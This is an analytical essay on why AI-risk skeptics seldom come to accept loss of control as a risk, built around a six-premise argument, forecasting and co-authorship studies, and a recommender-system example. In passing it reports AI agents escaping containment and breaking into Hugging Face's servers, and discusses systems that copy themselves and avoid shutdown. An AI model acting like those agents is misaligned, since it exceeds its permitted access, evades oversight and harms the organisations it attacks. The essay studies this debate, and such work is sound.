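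The groups agreed much more about the very long term. The "severe negative effects" in the last row could be extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Skeptics who put the chance of a catastrophe this century at about 1 in 800 still thought there was nearly a 1 in 3 chance that AI would eventually cause such effects. They accepted that AI could become powerful enough to have enormous effects, but expected this to take longer and to give people time to adapt. Mitchell and Bengio had a similar unacknowledged disagreement about timing at the Munk Debate.

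Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning whether evaluators had found this would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The forecasters expected dramatic-sounding evidence to do little to narrow their disagreement, so it is less surprising that LeCun and others reacted so differently to the Hugging Face intrusion.

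The small samples make the exact figures unreliable, and the participants made their forecasts before AI agents could work by themselves for long periods. But the project is hard to dismiss as a test of whether argument can change minds under good conditions. The skeptics remained skeptical even though the participants had weeks, a structured process and a reason to listen.

### Working together without agreeing

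Joint work can succeed even when neither side persuades the other. The *Common Ground* essay of November 2025 lists recommendations shared by authors who still disagreed about superintelligence. Narayanan and Russell were both senior advisers on the 2024 report that Bengio chaired. Its contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major", and a disclaimer says that the report doesn't represent the views of any individual contributor. It would therefore be unfair to cite participation in the report as evidence that Narayanan feared extinction or that Russell didn't.

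Such cooperation is uncommon among researchers who write technical papers. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety here means work on dangers such as deceptive or uncontrollable systems, and ethics means work on bias and other present harms. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same community. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two communities.

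The 80 per cent figure has to be compared with what chance would produce, which depends on the relative sizes of the communities. If people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be within a single community if the two were equally large, and 82 per cent would be if one were nine times as large as the other. The concentration of the links between the communities is more informative. When Roytburg and Miller removed a small number of well-connected authors from the network, the communities became much more separate, so the contact between them depends on a few people who might change jobs or lose interest.

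Co-authorship records can't show why the communities are separate. Gebru and Bender distrust the motives and assumptions of people who work on extinction, but researchers may also know different people, attend different conferences and apply for different grants. The records also leave out private conversation. Two authors might write about a narrow technical problem without discussing what worries them, so more joint papers would be a sign of contact but wouldn't show that beliefs were converging.

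Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the extinction statement, has also researched how to reveal and reduce bias in AI, and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. He has urged more researchers to work on safety and warned that understating what language models can do is dangerous. His essay on that danger was among the texts that Gates and Burns' readers liked best. But Bowman already accepted both bias and extinction as risks, so his career doesn't show that working on bias leads people to worry about loss of control.

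### Proposals for a joint agenda

Roytburg and Miller want the communities to share benchmarks, conferences and research methods. Others have proposed joint political demands. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published a letter calling for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. In March 2026 FLI published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which objects to companies replacing people in more and more roles and to power concentrating in unaccountable institutions. Several skeptics have expressed the same fears about jobs and power.

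Lazar and colleagues, writing from the skeptical side, similarly wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and are ready to deal with new ones as researchers learn more. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling today's. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building superintelligent systems. Many people who fear extinction would be happy to put that question to a vote.

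A shared agenda is most useful where the same measure addresses both sides' concerns. People who fear extinction from AI often draw a comparison with climate policy, where few people think concern about long-term warming distracts from air pollution. The comparison works because burning less coal reduces both. Similarly, a duty to report serious AI incidents might reveal both biased systems and systems that escaped their test environments.

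The two groups can't always find such a measure, and a joint agenda can then hide real differences. The October 2023 letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future* offered licensing as a remedy for present harms, but LeCun and Ng expect licensing to worsen one of the harms they fear by handing control of AI to a few companies. Open-weight models cause the same difficulty. A researcher studying bias may want the weights published so that anyone can examine them, while a colleague who fears misuse or loss of control may want them kept private. Both can sign a demand for "accountable AI", but they will disagree about what the law should require.

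People who support a measure out of concern about AI bias may also feel deceived if an organiser later presents their support as alarm about extinction, as Schneier found when he read the headlines about his own signature. An agreement limited to a specific rule, with each side's reasons stated separately, would avoid this, but it would probably attract fewer signatures than a 22-word sentence.

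## What the cases share and why acceptance rarely widened

Open letters and eight weeks of discussion moved few skeptics towards accepting loss of control as a risk, so the obstacle is probably what each of them already believes. The table compares the people in the cases by four strengths of concession: calling a risk real, ranking it above extinction, supporting a measure against it, and applying the reasons for concern to what AI does on its own. Melanie Mitchell's entry takes account of two texts from 2026. In Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), an interview of 30 March, she said that science fiction had primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence* appeared in The Yale Review on 8 June.

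| Person | Risks accepted | Strength of concession | Remedy preferred | Latest statement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Control of AI by a few companies; misuse, with less alarm | Real, ranked above extinction, supports a measure | Open models | 12 October 2026: an AI takeover is science fiction |
| Andrew Ng | Bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs, power concentration, deepfakes | Mostly just real; supports a few measures | Rules for applications; open platforms | 17 September 2026: extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science" |
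| Melanie Mitchell | Disinformation, bias, misplaced trust in AI, limited misuse | Real, ranked above extinction | Better tests; collective decisions about how to use AI | 8 June 2026: language models have no desires of their own |
| Timnit Gebru | Exploited workers, bias, power concentration, environmental damage | Real, ranked above extinction, supports costly measures | Transparency and liability | 5 November 2026: interview on executives' conduct and data centres |
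| Emily Bender | Exploited workers, bias, surveillance, synthetic media | Real, ranked above extinction, supports costly measures | Transparency and accountability | 4 May 2026: superintelligence is "never gonna happen" |
| Gary Marcus | Misuse, accidents, power concentration, weak control over AI | All four | Legal duties for developers | 10 September 2026: AI will not kill everyone by 2030 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Systemic harms, misuse, contained loss of control | All four | Resilience, control of agents, company liability | 14 September 2026: loss-of-control incidents are urgent but not inherently catastrophic |
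| Fei-Fei Li | Bias, deepfakes | Real, supports a measure | Transparency; public investment in research | None found on extinction |

Mitchell and Bender made their latest statements before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so those statements can't show what either of them thinks of the incident.

Most of the remedies these skeptics propose would restrain people, such as executives who keep models secret or employers who exploit workers. Only Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor put much emphasis on controlling what AI systems do by themselves. Taking other AI risks seriously doesn't necessarily bring a skeptic closer to accepting loss of control. Gebru and Bender want rules that would cost companies a great deal, yet they are further from accepting it than LeCun, who expects very capable machines that will need guardrails.

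### Six premises from misuse to loss of control

Someone who fears misuse already accepts that AI can make a person more dangerous. An advocate could try to lead that person to loss of control in six steps:

1. AI can give a person the means to do great harm.
2. AI can act for long periods with little supervision.
3. Training does not reliably give it the aims its developers intended.
4. It may therefore use those means for ends nobody intended.
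5. Attempts to contain or correct it could fail.
6. The failure could be vast and irreversible.

The argument starts with means of doing harm that a skeptic has already granted. The question is whether an AI system might use them without a criminal's instructions. The argument can begin without showing that AI would seek power, but its fifth premise depends on instrumental convergence, because a system with the wrong aim has a reason to resist correction only if correction would interfere with that aim. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence could accept the first four premises and still expect the faults to be easy to fix.

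Mitchell stops early in the argument. In 2023 she doubted that AI would give malicious people a powerful new way to destroy humanity, which limits the first premise. In The Yale Review she writes that a large language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations". Her objection is to a stronger claim than the third premise, which requires only that training can produce the wrong aim, whether or not the aim is self-generated.

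Some of Mitchell's own evidence supports a mild version of the third premise. She describes a neural network that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions. The people training it did not notice at first. She uses the example to show that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. She could fairly say that a bad shortcut isn't an aim, but in an agent that acts for days without supervision, it could do much of the damage that a bad aim would.

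Ng is harder to place, because he dismisses the whole argument. Constantin reported that in December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. If he doubted all six premises equally, he would give each about a 7 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were. That would be very low for the second premise, now that agents do long tasks by themselves. If he gave each of the first four premises 50 per cent, he would have to give the last two together less than two in a million. He hasn't explained which premise deserves that much doubt. His figure also covers extinction through misuse, so he would have to be nearly certain that no malicious person will use AI to kill everyone in that time.

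Gebru and Bender object to the language of the second and fourth premises. They accept that a model can produce racist text nobody asked for, but they attribute harm to the "people and corporations deploying automated systems". By describing agents as taking "random actions", Bender denies that they have goals. A limited search found no statement from either of them on how their view applies to agents that chose a target by themselves.

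LeCun rejected the third premise for the rogue agents when he told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". But in 2019 he agreed that people cannot foresee everything a fixed objective will lead to, and in 2023 he called language models "intrinsically unsafe". He most clearly disagrees with the fifth premise, since he has said for years that engineers will notice faults and correct them. He also objected to the sixth when he claimed in Seoul, as 박 reported, that progress will be gradual.

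Marcus accepts the first four premises, at least as serious possibilities, and much of the fifth. He doubts the sixth, that a failure would kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first four for existing systems and agree that containment has failed. They describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" that, with the right investment and policies, control can keep pace with capability (Kapoor and Narayanan on the incidents). That places them between the fifth and sixth premises. Li has said too little about autonomous AI for anyone to place her.

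Some of this disagreement is about the word "control". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI loss of control* that even people who write at length about losing control don't first define it. If control means that agents never act outside their limits, OpenAI lost it in July. OpenAI kept control, though its own actions contributed little, if the word means that people can stop an agent before it does irreparable damage. LeCun and Kapoor could agree on every fact about the intrusion and still disagree about the fifth premise.

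Others who entered the debate that autumn rejected an argument that nobody in this dispute needs to make, since none of the six premises involves an AI system coming alive or resenting anyone. In Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, called it "complete and absolute nonsense" to think that AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He also compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite and said that agents are another matter, so he may accept more of the premises than the headline suggests.

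### How little misalignment adds once misuse is certain

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed a poll in 2023 that separates misuse from misalignment. He asked experts to give probabilities to four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
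- **C:** if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** even if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He then combined the answers, treating B and C as independent:

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The expression in square brackets is the chance that misuse, misalignment, or both occur. The probabilities in this table are invented, and all figures are percentages.

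| Respondent | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects misuse but not misalignment | 50 | 80 | 0 | 90 | 4.0 |
| Expects misuse, and thinks misalignment as likely as not | 50 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Expects misuse but not misalignment, and trusts the defences | 50 | 80 | 0 | 99.9 | 0.04 |

Persuading the first respondent about misalignment raises their estimate of the risk by only half a percentage point, because they already thought misuse was likely to cause trouble. Trust in the defences makes a hundredfold difference to the estimate. A skeptic can therefore be almost certain that people will misuse AI and still think the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Discussing whether the defences would hold is more likely to change that skeptic's estimate than arguing further about misuse.

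Bengio's formula simplifies by using a single figure for the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would be fairly comfortable with this, because they expect a well-protected power grid to resist criminals and machines alike. But the threat of prison, which deters some criminals, would not deter a machine. A respondent who thinks existing defences work much better against people than against AI needs two figures, and for that respondent misalignment could matter far more than the table implies.

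### A catastrophe without a rogue machine

The harms that skeptics accept can also lead to a catastrophe that doesn't depend on AI having unintended aims. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) considers what would happen if several of these harms made one another worse. He assumes that no single group comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an agent that pursues its goal without limit. Many skeptics expect these conditions to hold.

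In Bales's model, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and easier access to weapons, which together do much more damage than they would separately. The combined damage is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, which for Bales includes a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. For example, unemployment might make people angry, disinformation might turn that anger against elections, and a government might then use AI surveillance to abolish them.

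Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might strengthen defences, so he doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. But his paper shows that someone worried about bias and lost jobs could come to accept an existential risk while still rejecting the third and fourth premises. Gebru's concerns could widen in this direction much more easily than towards misalignment. People who count outreach as successful only when it persuades someone of the risk from a rogue machine would miss that change.

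### Whether people see AI as a tool

Mitchell's record fits the idea that skeptics stop short of loss of control because they see AI as a tool. In The Yale Review she describes a proposal by other scholars to think of language models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. She argues that the metaphor affects policy. People who see AI as a tool may regulate its applications, as they do with medical devices and cars, while those who see it as an agent with an urge for power may want limits on the computing used to train it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of library will readily worry about how people use it, but not about it having plans of its own.

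Field's survey found the same split between researchers who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. But LeCun doesn't fit this split, because he wants to build machines that plan, pursue objectives and may surpass people, yet he doesn't fear losing control of them. He has compared governing them to governing corporations. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit well either. In 2025 they objected to treating AI as akin to a separate species, and a year and a half later they accepted that agents had escaped control.

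The tool metaphor also rules out less than it seems to. Mitchell's comparisons include markets and bureaucracies, which can produce results that nobody in them wanted and nobody can easily reverse.

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra make a philosophical version of the objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They think the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself, because a truly general intelligence would notice when carrying out a command had become absurd and would stop to ask what the command meant. In their view, today's models can't do this because they only extend a "plot" that earlier text has set in motion, so an agent that seems to go rogue is showing the limits of its intelligence.

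If Archer and Suhendra are right about today's models, that is a reason to worry about the fourth premise. A system that can break into a company's servers but cannot recognize that its task has become absurd is dangerous without being generally intelligent. Their argument is stronger against the risk from a future superintelligence, but like Mitchell's argument at the Munk Debate, it assumes that a machine able to work out what people really want would also do it.

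### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

LeCun is the clearest case of a skeptic whose remedy for one AI harm leads him away from worrying about misalignment. He favors open models as a remedy for concentrated power, but many who fear loss of control want the most capable models kept private. If he accepted their argument, he would have to weigh one fear against the other. His stake in open models gives him a reason to examine the argument critically, though it doesn't show that his criticisms are wrong.

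Marcus shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power but supported SB 1047 because he also feared misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour openness but still called for urgent work on controlling agents. Disagreement over remedies therefore explains a good deal about who opposed the bill, but much less about who believes AI could escape control.

The two sides' remedies don't always conflict. Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists the dangers Ng takes seriously alongside the one he calls fiction. The paragraph names cyberattacks, disinformation and easier access to biological weapons, as well as unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. Legislators could write one set of duties covering all these dangers without first settling which was more likely. The hardest conflict is over publishing model weights, because publication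 can't be undone.

### Competition for attention

Gebru and Bender fit this explanation best, because they have said since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Someone who believes that would expect even a sympathetic discussion of misalignment to divert some attention, and a public concession to divert more. Mitchell made a related complaint to Riley. She said that more famous people get much more attention for claims she considers wrong, such as that AI systems are "scheming", and that politicians are making policy based on those claims.

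Bengio is the counterexample. He had written about discrimination and concentrated power before he warned of catastrophe, and in the FAQ he rejects the idea that concern for one has to reduce concern for the other. He proposes a single regulatory framework, centred on human rights, for all of AI's harms. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support him on public opinion, but not on how legislators spend their time.

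Competition for attention can explain why a skeptic refuses to discuss extinction, but not why they are skeptical. Mitchell, for example, mainly objects that the claims are false, and only secondarily that they are popular.

### The demand for observed evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor largely resisted the AI Futures Project's argument about AI companies' precautions in 2025, but came to accept it after agents escaped. Their change of view fits the idea that skeptics are waiting for something they can observe. LeCun's response doesn't fit, because he saw the same incidents and had "zero concerns". Observing an escape can't settle the matter for someone who attributes it to a leaky sandbox.

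Asking for evidence is reasonable, but the evidence available differs between premises. By late 2026 there was direct evidence for the first four: tests of hacking ability, agents that worked for long periods, training that had rewarded unintended methods, and an attack on a target nobody had chosen. The only evidence for the fifth came from contained failures, since an irreversible global failure can't be observed until it has happened. Someone who requires observed evidence for every premise will therefore reject the argument even if it is true.

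Skeptics also apply the standard unevenly. Mitchell, Gebru and Bender, for example, all treated disinformation as a serious harm in 2023. Early in 2025, Bales judged that AI text was about as persuasive as human-written text, but that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to affect elections so far.

Messages tailored to individuals might be more persuasive, but Bales wrote that researchers needed to do more work to establish how large the effect is. He also thought that disinformation could influence elections more as AI improves.

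The evidence about disinformation therefore resembles the evidence about loss of control. In both cases, AI systems have shown a worrying ability, but the society-wide damage people fear is much harder to demonstrate.

Skeptics can reasonably accept disinformation as a risk on weaker evidence than they require for loss of control, because its mechanism is familiar from a century of propaganda. The usual remedies for disinformation are also fairly cheap, whereas a pause in AI development would be very expensive. That difference is a reason to ask for more evidence before supporting a pause, but not to think loss of control less likely.

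### Distrust and employment

Many skeptics distrust the people who issue the warnings. LeCun told Forlini that effective altruism was "super toxic" and that people working on AI safety usually had an agenda. Ng accuses the industry of stoking fear to shape regulation, and sees the September 2026 warnings as part of that effort. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, examined the resignation posts that followed Jacob Coxon's and found people imitating one another, but no sign of a coordinated campaign.

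Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, shares this distrust. In Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview in the newspaper Libération, he called the companies' requests for regulation "theater". He thinks they intend to carry on and want complete control over how they are regulated. He also said that young employees who resign claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. That is at most half true of Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested but kept a stake in OpenAI.

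Jordan blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on bad engineering, and observed that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. The comparison is a good criticism of OpenAI. But it also implies that AI can be dangerous, since chemical engineers are careful because some of what they handle can explode.

Distrust of AI executives can make a person more or less skeptical of extinction risk, depending on whom they distrust and why. Someone who thinks executives are lying about the danger will discount their warnings, while someone who thinks they are reckless will expect worse accidents. Marcus strongly distrusts AI executives, and his distrust of Elon Musk raised his estimate of extinction risk.

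Employment explains even less. LeCun is the best evidence for it, because he admitted that working for Meta influenced his opinion "to some extent", but his views did not soften after he left. Jordan and Mitchell are skeptics with no AI company to defend. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were among the people with most to lose from a slowdown, yet they asked for ways to bring one about.

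### Two readings of recommendation systems

Recommendation systems choose which posts, videos or articles each user of a website sees. Skeptics and people who fear loss of control can agree that these systems have done harm, but they describe that harm in ways that lead to different conclusions.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2018 essay, *What worries me about AI*, that fears of an AI takeover were misplaced and that the real danger was companies and governments using AI to manipulate people. A social network can measure what its users believe and decide what they see. Its owner can therefore have the system repeatedly show someone a post, observe the reaction and choose the next post to move the person closer to a target. Chollet wanted users to be able to set the system's goals themselves.

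In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell gives an example of a machine pursuing a badly chosen objective. A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by learning what they like, because people with extreme tastes are easier to predict. He had made a similar point about Facebook to LeCun that same year.

For example, suppose a system will show a reader 1,000 articles. She clicks on 10 per cent of balanced articles, so showing her only those produces 100 clicks. If the system instead starts with 200 angry articles, she clicks on only 5 per cent of them, or 10. By then her tastes have shifted, and she clicks on 30 per cent of the remaining 800 articles, which are also angry, for another 240 clicks. The second strategy produces 250 clicks in total, so a system that learns from long-run clicks will settle on it, even though nobody at the company wanted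 to make her angry and the system has no representation of politics.

Chollet and Russell could be describing the same website and the same angry reader, but they explain the harm differently. Chollet attributes it to the owner, who chooses where to push the reader, so in his reading the harm would end if every owner were honest. This fits the first premise, in which AI gives people the means to do harm. Russell attributes it to a wrong objective, which would keep causing harm even under an honest owner, so his reading fits the third and fourth premises.

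Each reading also has its own remedy, and neither remedy is enough to solve the other problem. Letting users choose the goal would stop an owner from secretly choosing one, but a user who asked for "interesting" articles might get the same shift in taste if the system still measured interest by clicks. A better objective would help only if the company were honest. Whether feeds have changed many people's politics is a separate, disputed question.

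Recommendation systems could therefore have led skeptics from accepting misuse risks to accepting misalignment risks, since a skeptic can accept Russell's account without believing in superintelligence. LeCun came close to accepting it in 2019, but he took Facebook's change of objective as evidence that people can correct such systems. The example supports the premises up to the fourth but doesn't settle the fifth. Russell has kept pressing that question, and in November 2026 he was asking who stays in control as agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

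### What moved Bengio and Hinton

Bengio was concerned about bias and about power concentrating in a small, unrepresentative group, and later came to fear catastrophe from AI that nobody controls. This is the order we would expect if outreach based on accepted harms worked, but he doesn't say that his earlier concerns led him to the later one.

By his own account, Bengio changed his mind because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He used to think superhuman AI was so far away that trying to make it safe would be like writing rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. He had expected it in 20 to 100 years. After seeing the new systems, he raised his estimate of AI's capabilities, shortened his forecast to 5 to 20 years, and decided that governments adapt too slowly to wait. He also said he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

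Bengio's recommendations still reflect his earlier concerns. He wanted international organisations to develop the most powerful systems without serving any single company or country, and he wanted the profits shared. Someone who feared only misalignment might have been content to leave the work to one careful company. By 16 September 2026 he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). In his November interview with CBS News he spoke of "racing towards huge dangers".

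Geoffrey Hinton had also accepted the risk of one form of misuse years before he feared loss of control. He and LeCun both signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, but they later reached opposite conclusions about loss of control. When Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, he told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer thought so.

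One of his reasons, which Bengio repeats in the FAQ, was that computers can share what they learn much faster than brains can. Many copies of a digital model can learn from different material at the same time and then share the results by exchanging trillions of parameters, while people can pass on only a few bits per second through language. If 1,000 copies each studied a different subject, every copy could end up with what all of them had learned.

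Jordan finds none of this credible. He told Cerf that Hinton believes scientists have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon, copy it at will and combine what the copies learn until superintelligence results. But Bengio's version of the argument requires only that digital systems can pool their learning in a way that brains can't, not that anyone understands the brain. It still doesn't show how far such learning would go. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, and that ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists.

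Bengio and Hinton were both influenced by how quickly language models improved, and they changed their timelines before they changed their view of the danger. LeCun watched the same models improve and concluded that they were a dead end, so he saw no reason to expect superhuman machines sooner. The three men's accounts may be incomplete, since people often don't know exactly what changed their minds. But none of the three says that worrying about misuse, bias or powerful companies persuaded him that AI could escape control.
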